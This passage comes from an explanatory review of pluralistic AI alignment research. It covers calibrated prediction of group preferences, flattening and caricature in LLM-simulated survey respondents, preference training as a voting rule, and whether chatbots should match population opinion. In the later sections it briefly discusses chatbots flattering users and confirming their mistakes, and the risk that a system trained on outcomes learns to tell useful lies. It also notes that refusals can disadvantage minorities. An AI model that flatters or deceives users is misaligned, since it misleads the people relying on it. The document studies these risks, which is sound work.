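The penalty on group shares gives more weight to groups whose judgements differ most from the overall pattern. It seems to help, since the model was overconfident without it on the larger DICES dataset of chatbot safety ratings.

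For choices between two replies, the method drops this penalty and gives each group its own temperature, u:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−((r(y) − r(y′)) / u)).

A higher temperature brings the predictions for a group closer to 50%, so the model can be less confident about groups whose choices are harder to predict.

Parappan and Henao test calibration by sorting each group's predictions into ten bins and fitting a straight line through the observed frequencies. The slope is 1 for a calibrated model and below 1 for an overconfident one. The table compares their method with a model trained only on majority labels. The slopes are averaged over groups, while the performance figures cover all judgements together. Performance is measured by pairwise accuracy for HH, Anthropic's dataset of preferences between chatbot replies. For the other datasets it is measured by AUC, the chance that the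 model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 on both measures.

| Dataset | Groups based on | Performance, majority labels | Performance, MC-STL | Slope, majority labels | Slope, MC-STL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValuePrism, duties | Reasons | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| ValuePrism, rights | Reasons | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
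| HH | Value categories | 0.61 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| DICES | Demographics | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 1.02 |

A simpler model with a separate output for each group was almost as well calibrated on two of these datasets, with slopes of 1.02 on the duties and 0.96 on HH. Much of the improvement therefore comes from telling the model which group it is predicting for, rather than from the details of MC-STL.

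On HH, the slope averages 1.00, but the model picks the preferred reply only 64% of the time. Its probabilities are often near 50%, and they match how often it is right. The value categories in HH describe the pairs of replies rather than the raters, so the result does not show whether the model is calibrated for different groups of people.

### Does the reason reveal the answer?

On ValuePrism, the method assigns each test case to a group using the reason that accompanies the judgement, and that reason might reveal the judgement.

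Parappan and Henao used entropy to calculate how much of the disagreement about each situation disappears once the group is known. The figure was 85% to 99% on the ValuePrism data, so at first sight the reasons account for almost all of the disagreement.

But these percentages would be high even if the judgements were grouped at random. ValuePrism has only about seven judgements per situation, divided between values, rights and duties, so a group often contains just one judgement of a situation and therefore no disagreement. If two conflicting judgements are assigned at random to three groups, they end up in different groups two thirds of the time, leaving no disagreement within any group. With ten groups, this happens 90% of the time.

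The model's performance is better evidence. On the duties, assigning judgements to groups at random gave an AUC of 0.62, while grouping them by reasons gave 0.78. The reasons therefore contain information about the answer but don't fully reveal it, since the AUC would then be close to 1.

Whether using the reasons is fair depends on the task. In ValuePrism, the reason is a value, right or duty, and the judgement is whether it supports or opposes an action, so the reason is part of the question. A language model supplied most of these judgements. A real person, by contrast, usually explains a choice only after making it.

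The DICES result avoids this problem because raters are grouped by age, gender, ethnicity, country and education, which a system could know beforehand. It is therefore the best evidence here that the method can improve predictions for real people. The test used new conversations but did not hold out raters, so it does not show that the calibration extends to new people.

Parappan and Henao suggest that a working system could ask users for their reasons, let them select the values that matter to them, or use demographic facts where appropriate. A stronger test of the method would have people select their values before seeing the two replies, then check the model's probabilities against the replies they choose.

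## Which people and opinions can a good average score hide?

A model can predict the overall share correctly but misjudge each group if its errors for different groups cancel out. Suppose half of the hundred residents who considered car-free streets cycle to work and half drive. The expansion reply appeals to 35 of the 50 cyclists (70%) and 27 of the 50 drivers (54%), or 62% overall. A model that predicts the reply will appeal to all 50 cyclists and 12 of the drivers (24%) also gets 62%.

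The simulated cyclists all prefer the same reply, although 15 of the real ones prefer the other. This is flattening, in which simulated members of a group resemble one another more than real members do. The gap between cyclists and drivers has also grown from 16 points to 76. This is caricature, in which the simulation exaggerates differences between groups.

A statistic called eta squared (η²) responds to both. It is the share of the total variation in answers that lies between groups, not within them. For two equal groups and a yes/no answer,

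η² = (half the gap between the groups)² / (s(1 − s)),

where s is the overall share who say yes. Travelling by bike or car explains 0.08²/0.2356 = 2.7% of the variation among the real residents, but 61% among the simulated ones.

### Too little variety within groups

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared answers from four 2023 models with those of 3,200 participants from 16 American groups, such as Black women, millennials and people with impaired vision. The participants answered in their own words. One question was about what it is like to belong to the group in America today, and others were about politics or whether a message was offensive. The models answered as members of the same groups, 100 times per question.

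The researchers measured variety by the share of unusual words and phrases, the average distance in meaning between two answers, the total spread of meanings, and how many of five categories the answers covered. The models' answers were less varied than people's on nearly every measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five categories. When models answered as a non-binary person, they often described how hard it was to have "their" pronouns ignored, as if all non-binary people used the same ones, though one real participant used both "he" and "they".

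Making GPT-4's word choices more random did not solve the problem. At the most random setting, its answers contained as many unusual words as people's, but only because the answers had become incoherent. The other three measures stayed below the human level.

Wang and colleagues blame a training objective that rewards likely text, but that explanation is incomplete because log loss also rewards predicting uncommon answers at their true frequency. Hu and colleagues' comparison of base and instruction-tuned models suggests that later training is responsible instead. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that alignment fine-tuning narrowed the variation in simulated survey answers across 12 countries.

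*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) finds the same lack of variety in multiple-choice answers when it compares simulated respondents with those in the American National Election Studies. In one comparison, 30% of the real subgroups and 80% of those simulated by GPT-4 were nearly unanimous, meaning that more than 95% of respondents gave the same answer. A small subgroup can be unanimous by chance, so even the 30% may overstate how much people agree.

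A model can also reproduce an outsider's idea of a group. Wang and colleagues tested whether each model's answers were closer to those written by members of a group or to imitations written by people outside it. Four models and six measures of closeness gave 24 comparisons per group on the question about life in America. The models were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. In one answer about immigration, which GPT-4 wrote as a person with impaired vision, it included a remark about not being able to fully see images of crowds at the border.

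Using a name common among Black Americans, instead of the label "Black man" or "Black woman", usually brought the models' answers closer to those of real Black participants, though not all the way. The problem did not appear when the task was to judge whether messages were offensive, because the groups' answers differed little.

### Exaggerated differences between groups

*When Synthetic Users Fail* compares η², the share of variation in answers that a trait explains, for real people and for two Claude and two Llama models. In the General Social Survey, political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explain 1.5% of the variation among Americans and up to 67% among the models' answers.

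The researchers simulated only about 100 people per question, and small samples exaggerate differences between groups. Even if the seven political categories did not truly differ, η² would average about 6%. That is far too little to explain 67%, but it could account for some of the smaller discrepancies.

These distortions appeared even though the models' stated distributions matched the overall shares well. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's distributions for the American survey, demographic traits typically explained about 10 percentage points too much of the variation. A separate test used single answers to check which group held an opinion most strongly. Sonnet's answers indicated the wrong group in half of the American cases and 72% of the World Values Survey cases.

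Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, propose a measure that distinguishes differences that are too large from differences that are too small. They calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each country's answers and the average of all the countries, then average over countries and questions. The score, CDP, is

CDP = divergence among simulated countries / divergence among real countries.

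A score of 100% means that the simulation preserves the size of the differences between countries. Chae and colleagues call a higher score caricature and a lower one flattening. Here, "flattening" means that the simulated countries are too alike, not that people within a country are.

Suppose 70% of people in one country and 50% in another support car-free streets. A model that predicts 60% for both is off by 10 points each time, and its CDP is zero. A model that predicts 80% and 40% is also off by 10 points each time, but its CDP is about 420%, because CDP grows roughly with the square of the predicted gap, and this gap is twice the real one. CDP doesn't depend on the gap's direction, so a model that predicts 50% for the first country and 70% for the second would score 100% despite reversing them.

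Chae and colleagues used four open models to simulate 300 people per country. The simulated people answered six World Values Survey questions for six countries and a personality test for three.

| Information in the prompt | CDP |
|---|---|
| Country only | 184–501% |
| A one-line persona, assigned to a country and expanded | 44–99% |
| Detailed traits, beliefs and lifestyle | 14–59% |

The detailed profiles gave the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence from real answers in six of eight tests, but also the lowest CDP in all eight. An evaluator who chose a method by its fit to each country would therefore usually pick the one that removed most of the differences between countries. One cause may be that the researchers drew the profile details from the same list for every country.

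Other studies also find that models understate the differences between groups in some cases and exaggerate them in others. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that groups whose real answers differ substantially often receive very similar simulated ones. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the result depends on what the model has to predict. Real people's associations barely differed between groups, and neither did a GPT model's when it imitated individuals, but the model separated the groups sharply when it described what each group thinks.

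### Answering from the profile

Flattening and caricature can share a cause, which Suchecki and Florès (2026) call over-determination in *Answering the persona, not the person*. A profile determines a simulated person's answers far more than a real person's. Simulated people with the same profile then give nearly the same answer, and small differences between profiles can determine which answer they give.

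The researchers wrote 14,000 profiles of participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each profile gave one participant's country, nine facts about their circumstances and their answers to 21 questions about personal values, such as how much they care about nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as that participant, each in a separate prompt. The researchers fitted separate regressions to predict people's answers and each model's answers from the profiles, and tested them on profiles they had left out.

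| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the source's own variation that the profile explains | 19% | 70% | 73% |
| Variation the profile explains (total human variation = 1) | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Remaining variation, on the same scale | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Correlation with the typical human answer for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the matched participant's answer | Not applicable | 0.28 | 0.26 |

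The remaining variation among real people comes from everything the profile omits, including personal history, passing moods and careless answers. Carelessness alone can't explain the gap, because even if random error made up half of the variation in people's answers, the profile would explain only about 38% of the other half.

Both models' answers were closer to the typical answer for a profile than real people's answers were, but they predicted individual participants' answers poorly. The typical answer, which the regression estimates from other people's data, was a better predictor than either model, with a correlation of 0.44 with a participant's own answer.

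Giving the typical answer is reasonable for guessing what one person will say, but not for simulating a population, because it removes the disagreements among people with the same profile.

The models relied heavily on whichever profile fact was closest in meaning to the question. For example, one question was whether the government should reduce income differences. The importance a person placed on equal treatment accounted for 67% of what the profile explained in GPT-5-mini's answers, but only 14% in people's own answers, where country mattered most, at 36%. When the researchers withheld the three most influential facts for each question, the profile explained about half as much variation, and GPT-5-mini relied on a few of the remaining facts.

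Asking GPT-5-mini the same question again did not restore the missing variety. Its answers varied between runs only 12% as much as real people's answers vary after accounting for their profiles.

Some opinions were almost absent from the models' answers. In the survey, 20.1% of participants said they were "not at all interested" in politics, but the models gave that answer only 0.1% of the time. GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" for 88.6% of the profiles, compared with 33.2% of participants.

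Suchecki and Florès always placed the personal values last in the profile, just before the question, which may have increased the values' influence. They also tested only two fairly small models. But Bang and colleagues found similar distortions in the newer GPT-6.1-Sol. On one of their surveys, its answers varied less than half as much as people's answers did within each American party, and it exaggerated the gap between the parties.

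### Drift towards popular preferences

A model can also predict that a person holds a more common preference than the one they actually hold. Lyu, Zhang and van de Weijer (2026) call this preference collapse in *PrefMoE*. They studied multimodal models, which take images as well as text, so their results do not show how often text-only models make the same error.

The models answered questions about 50 users' tastes in areas such as travel, fashion and entertainment. Some questions asked whether a user liked something outside that user's recorded preferences. A wrong "yes" counts as collapse if the item is more popular among the users than a reference item chosen from the person's real preferences:

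collapse rate = wrong "yes" answers about more popular items / all yes/no questions about items the user does not prefer.

If someone's recorded preference is kayaking, the model's error counts when it accepts yoga, a more popular choice, but not when it accepts falconry, a less popular one.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B, given written descriptions of each user's preferences, had a collapse rate of 50% before fine-tuning and 40% afterwards. The PrefMoE method stores what users have in common separately from how each one differs. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it reduced the collapse rate to 11% and raised accuracy on preference questions from 59% to 79%.

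However, a model that says "yes" to everything would also have a high collapse rate. One fine-tuned model reached 79%, so at least 79% of the relevant questions must have been about more popular items, and most wrong "yes" answers would count as collapse whatever their cause. A clearer test would compare how often a model wrongly accepts popular and unpopular items.

### What the human data leave out

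Evaluators need human answers to measure any of these failures, and narrow groups have few respondents. Dividing a survey of 1,000 people by five age bands, two genders and four religions leaves an average of 25 people per group. An observed share of 62% in a group that size has a margin of error of about 19 points. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees, in which 81% of the comparisons between groups had too few people to detect a small difference reliably. A model that seems to caricature a group could therefore be predicting a real difference that the survey was too small to detect.

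Broader groups have more members but hide more disagreement. Even the 31 facts in Suchecki and Florès's profiles explained only about a fifth of the variation in people's answers. Wu and Bodhwani therefore think demographic categories are easiest to defend when used to define and check a population, not as evidence that a group shares one viewpoint.

Chae and colleagues acknowledge that the survey year, translation, sample makeup and how people use rating scales may all contribute to the differences they measure between countries. If people in one country avoid the ends of a scale, their answers will look different even if their opinions are the same. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė note that researchers must test whether a translated questionnaire works the same way before comparing scores across languages.

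When people hold an opinion that none of the available answers expresses, the data do not record it, so a model can match the observed share of every answer without representing that opinion. Metrics for missing answers do not help, because they cover only the listed answers.

### Questions on which groups agree

Wu and Bodhwani recommend testing models on questions that different groups answer alike, because a model that relies on stereotypes may predict a difference between the groups when it should predict little or none.

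*When Synthetic Users Fail* includes such a test, which counts cases where real groups differed by at most 10 points but simulated groups differed by at least 25. On the World Values Survey, this happened in 28% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and up to 41% for other models. On a question about whether governments or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points, but simulated people differed by 74.

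Chance probably produced some of the smaller splits. If four groups of 25 simulated people all had a true share of 50%, the highest and lowest observed shares would differ by about 21 points on average, so chance could not plausibly explain a difference of 74 points.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found better results when they changed only one fact in a profile. Changing the person's gender moved the answers of 37 models by only 0.06 standard deviations, and the human survey had found no gender difference. Changing whether the person was a manager moved them by 0.49, close to the difference of 0.46 between real managers and other employees. Changing the person's education moved them by 0.33, compared with a difference of 0.44 in the human survey.

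This is evidence, though not conclusive, against the idea that models always exaggerate. Real managers may also differ from other employees in age, education and other ways, so changing the job alone should arguably have a smaller effect. The survey also included only about 63 men, too few to rule out a modest gender difference. *Probable but Not Valid* reports smaller effects for models that return a probability for each answer, whose answers typically moved by 0.22 standard deviations when the job changed.

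### When demographic information helps

Demographic information helps where it predicts opinion, as party and ideology do for many political questions. Suchecki and Florès cite another study of the European Social Survey in which naming the country raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports a test with hypotheses registered in advance. For three of the four group characteristics tested, simulated respondents correctly predicted which questions would divide people and in which direction. But they agreed with one another more than real people did. A researcher could therefore use them to choose survey questions, but would still need real people to measure how divided opinion is.

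Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, gave seven models the demographic profiles of 1,000 World Values Survey participants and asked 55 of the survey's questions. In five models, the profile raised the average correlation between a participant's real and simulated answers by 0.03 to 0.27. But 55% to 83% of the people those models simulated were closer to their group's median answers than the real participants were. That share was about 50% when the researchers replaced each participant's answers with those of another real member of the group.

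Simulated people can move away from the group's typical answers without representing real people more accurately. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the profile with a conversation that revealed facts about the user, the share of GPT-5.1's simulated people who were closer to the group median than the real person was fell from 81% to 32%. But the correlation with real answers also fell, from 0.613 to at most 0.574, which is below the 0.584 measured with no information about the person.

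A simulation can match a population without demographic profiles. In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) generate simulated people with varied attitudes, then choose and weight a small set of them to reproduce the known shares of survey answers. Across countries, a varied set could work better on average than one built for the country being simulated, but country-specific sets helped on questions where cultures diverge.

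An evaluator still needs to know who belongs to each group to find out which groups such a simulation misrepresents. The evaluator can use those records to check the model's errors without including the group labels in the model's prompt.

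## Should a system act on the distribution of opinion it predicts?

Knowing exactly what people prefer does not settle which answer a system should give them. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 people prefer answer A and the other 40 prefer answer B. A system could always give A, give A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, or give both equally often. If it can tell people apart, it could give each person their predicted favourite. For example, a system using Predictor 2 would give A to everyone in group 1, where 45 of the 50 people prefer A, and B to everyone in group 2, where 35 of the 50 prefer B.

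The table shows the average share of people who get the answer they prefer.

| Policy | Everyone | The 60 who prefer A | The 40 who prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give A | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Sample in the population's proportions | 52% | 60% | 40% |
| Give each answer half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Give each person the predicted favourite | 80% | 75% | 87.5% |

If 60 of 100 people prefer A and 40 prefer B, proportional sampling satisfies 52% of them on average, because 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Compared with always giving A, it disappoints 24 members of the majority to satisfy 16 members of the minority. If a system gives everyone A with the same probability q, average satisfaction is 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest when q is 1. The less satisfied group does best when q is 0.5. Proportional sampling sets q to 0.6, so it maximizes neither average satisfaction nor the satisfaction of the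 worse-off group. The argument for it therefore needs another basis, such as the view that a widely used system should voice opinions in proportion to how many people hold them.

Personalisation satisfies the most people here and serves the minority better than the majority, but only because the predictions are 80% accurate. At 60% accuracy, roughly what Sorensen and colleagues achieved with value profiles on PRISM, it would satisfy no more people than always giving A.

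A developer cannot choose between these policies on calibration alone, because the same calibrated probabilities could be used for any of them. The developer also has to decide how much it matters that some people never get the answer they want, and whether some would suffer more from this than others.

### The voting rule inside preference training

A developer who fits one reward model to everyone's choices has picked a rule for combining their preferences, perhaps without realising it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this procedure ranks replies by Borda count, which scores each reply by the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The majority's favourite wins when there are two replies but can lose when there are three.

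*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours, which scales up to the hundred people. Suppose there is also an answer C. The 60 people who prefer A rank B second and C last, while the other 40 rank B first, C second and A last. Across all the pairwise comparisons, A gets 120 votes (60 against B and 60 against C), B gets 140 and C gets 40. B therefore gets the highest score, although 60 people prefer A to B.

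Nobody ranks C first, but A would have won if the developer had left C out, so the choice of candidate replies can change the result. B is still a defensible winner, since nobody ranks it last and 40 people rank A last.

People can also turn a Borda count in their favor by lying. If 21 of the 60 people falsely reported that they preferred C to B, B would drop to 119 votes and A would win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists such misreporting among the failures to expect from preference training, along with the loss of rare but important preferences.

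Pairwise choices also leave out how much people care. Suppose A is worth one unit more than B to each of the 60, but B is worth five units more than A to each of the 40. Giving everyone B would produce more total benefit, 200 units against 60, but the votes would be the same if everyone cared equally. The Pell Grant example has this structure. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from such votes. Borda count does recover it when tastes vary in the same way for every reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that favouring intense preferences could be dangerous, because it gives more influence to people with extreme views.

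Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can reduce average satisfaction. In their model, people choose less consistently between replies they value almost equally, so the votes contain some information about strength of preference. Each reply is worth between 0 and 1 to a person, and a constant β sets how reliably people pick the one they value more. At β = 5, someone picks a reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0 in 99.3% of cases. Even then, if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best possible average satisfaction.

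For large β, the best method is Nash learning from human feedback, and Borda count's guarantee is at most about half as good. Nash learning searches for a mixture of replies that no other mixture beats in a vote. These guarantees describe worst cases, so they do not show how much satisfaction a typical chatbot loses.

A better guarantee for the average does not protect a minority. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that when there are two possible answers, both Nash learning and unrestricted reward maximisation always give the more popular one. If support for A rises from 49% to 51%, the answer every user receives changes from B to A. Under proportional sampling, only 2% of answers would change.

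Kim and colleagues propose that the share of the time each reply appears should be at least a fixed fraction of the share of people who rank it first. Sampling replies exactly in proportion to first choices, which voting theorists call random dictatorship, meets this standard fully. People would also have no reason to lie about B and C, because only first choices count. But first choices cannot be worked out from pairwise votes, as the example of two cities with identical votes on car-free streets showed. Their method therefore finds which sets of first choices are consistent with the votes and builds a compromise from them. An adjustable setting moves the result towards the reply that beats every other by majority vote, if there is one.

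### Whose preferences to record

Developers also set priorities when they decide whom to ask. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who can afford human labels for only 20% of comparisons and uses a language model's predictions for the rest. The predictions are less accurate for some people, so the training data misrepresents those people more.

They give each person a utility U, which is 1 minus the average Brier score of the labels that represent that person. A human label counts as free of error. The method repeatedly buys the label that it expects to add most to

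Σ w × (U + 0.5)^ρ / ρ, summed over all people.

The weight w lets a developer favour a chosen group, such as students who want a tutoring app to guide them with questions. Lower values of ρ give more priority to people the data represents poorly. At ρ = 1, the same improvement counts equally for everyone with the same weight. At ρ = −5, it counts about 2.5 times as much for someone with a utility of 0.7 as for someone with 0.9.

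Favouring one group can conflict with protecting the people who are worst represented. Ding and colleagues tested the method on four collections of invented people, with a random tenth of each as the favoured group. At ρ = 1, doubling that group's weight raised its utility by 9 to 10 percentage points, but the group took more than a third of the labels and utility fell for the worst-represented tenth. Lowering ρ to −5 restored 1.2 to 1.5 points of that tenth's utility.

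With both priorities in place, models trained on the data achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement they would have gained from correct labels for every comparison. But changing the priorities barely affected the trained models. In the two collections where the researchers varied them, scores on new comparisons differed by at most 0.13 points between settings, while the method beat random selection by at least 0.37 points. A developer who wants to help a neglected group therefore has to check the trained model as well as the data. Even accurate data for everyone would not settle whose preference should win when people disagree.

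### Should a chatbot match its population?

A simulated survey should match the population's opinions, because leaving out unpopular or offensive ones would make it inaccurate. People disagree about whether systems that answer the public should match them too. In their roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues argue that many societies value diversity of opinion for its own sake and that exposure to different ideas improves deliberation. Halpern and colleagues suggest sampling from a calibrated set of reward models for tasks such as story writing, where a chatbot might otherwise keep repeating a few high-scoring replies. Matching also has democratic appeal because it gives the public a part in setting the norms.

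In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that aggregated preferences are the wrong target. Some common beliefs are false. If 30% of people believed a false claim about vaccines, a chatbot that matched the population would repeat it to three users in ten. Always giving the majority's answer would not solve this, because majorities can be wrong. Kazeev and Phan cite surveys in which the typical respondent in rich countries underestimated the share of the world's children who are vaccinated.

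Other common views are harmful. About 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and in some countries a majority do. Kazeev and Phan also cite a survey in which 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. This evidence is weaker, because someone can believe that and still want it to change.

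Sorensen and colleagues reply that a developer should first decide which answers are reasonable, then match the population's opinions only among those answers. If opinion splits 60%, 30% and 10% across three answers and the developer excludes the least common one, the chatbot gives the other two 67% and 33% of the time.

Kazeev and Phan want developers to state such limits openly and put them first. They propose that an AI should aim for competence while remaining accurate, honest and lawful, and adapt to people's values only where those standards allow. They reply to the objection that these standards are themselves Western by arguing that each can be tested without relying on public opinion, for example by checking whether a claim is true or a plan works. They reply to the objection that their proposal is undemocratic by arguing that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, and that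 "aggregate preference" in practice means the preferences of whichever raters a company paid.

However, their standards do not clearly exclude every view they want to exclude. Physical punishment at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, so the case against it must rest on evidence that it harms children. They also accept that there is no external test for values such as those about gender roles. Ruling out some views on gender therefore requires a moral judgement beyond the standards of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness.

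*Justice After Identity* (2026) treats preferences as evidence about what an AI should do, but not as the final standard. It calls for a procedure that separates legitimate disagreement from preventable harm. On this view, predicting opinion accurately is still useful because it shows who would object to a decision and how many. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes a broader criticism that technical work on pluralism may distract from the concentration of wealth and influence.

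### Balanced answers, refusals and flattery

Another drawback of sampling is that a user who receives A doesn't learn that 40% of people prefer B. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that disagreement should be visible in the conversation itself, which no distribution of outputs can guarantee.

On contested political questions, a chatbot could refuse to answer or present several views. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that neither is fully neutral. Refusing can favour the stronger side and could keep members of a minority from learning their rights. Presenting several views can overload the reader or make a weak position look as credible as a strong one. They still think developers should try to approximate neutrality and choose the method to suit the question.

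*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers encouraging evidence for balanced answers. It defines a neutral reply as one that both sides approve of equally, and as highly as possible. The researchers asked 7,434 Americans to rate replies on 20 issues, including abortion and gun control. Some replies gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging the trade-offs. The two sides' approval of these replies differed by less than 5% on average. Approval was also less than 10% below what one-sided replies received from people who agreed with them.

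A chatbot may therefore not have to choose between A and B. But participants read only one reply on each issue, so the study does not show how many would pick the one-sided reply if they saw both. Stray and colleagues limited their definition to disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, so it does not require balance on whether the climate is changing.

Approval is a poor guide when people favour flattering replies, as they did in PRISM-X. Kazeev and Phan point out that people say they want accuracy and honesty but often reward flattery in the moment. Personalisation makes this worse, because the reply a user is predicted to prefer may be the one that confirms their mistake.

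One remedy is to ask people what they would want if their belief were false. Kazeev and Phan consider this only a partial solution, because people's existing beliefs can still shape their answers. They would rather judge advice by its results, for example by whether a business plan produces a viable business. But a system trained on results could learn to tell useful lies, such as exaggerating a treatment's benefits so that patients keep taking it. Kazeev and Phan therefore require the system to be honest even when lying would produce better results.

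### Speaking for people nobody asked

A prediction can also expose or misrepresent the person it describes. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a value profile is a guess about someone's values, and that the person may not want those values inferred. Different values could explain the same ratings, and the model may pick one arbitrarily. Someone who rates rude conversations as harmless might care about free speech or might just find them funny.

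Sorensen and colleagues reply that people can read and correct a written profile, unlike the hidden representations many recommendation systems use. People could also write their own profiles and leave out whatever they want to keep private. They add that it may be fairer to represent people by values they endorse than by traits they did not choose, such as their country of birth. Sharing one profile among many similar raters could reduce the privacy risk further.

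Letting people edit their profiles changes the purpose of a profile from predicting what they will choose to representing what they want. Suppose Maria's profile includes a preference for flattering replies, inferred from her past choices, and she deletes it because she would rather hear the truth. The profile may then predict her choices less accurately but represent her wishes better. An evaluator who measured only individual accuracy would conclude that her edit made the profile worse.

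To edit her profile, Maria also has to know that it exists. If a company simulates someone as one of a thousand survey respondents, that person has no profile to open and may never learn of the simulation. The raters whose answers trained the model may have agreed to take part in a study, but that doesn't mean they agreed to let a model answer new questions on their behalf. If a city council relied on a simulated survey about car-free streets, even an accurate forecast would not give residents a say, and they could dispute the result only if the council disclosed how it had produced the figures.
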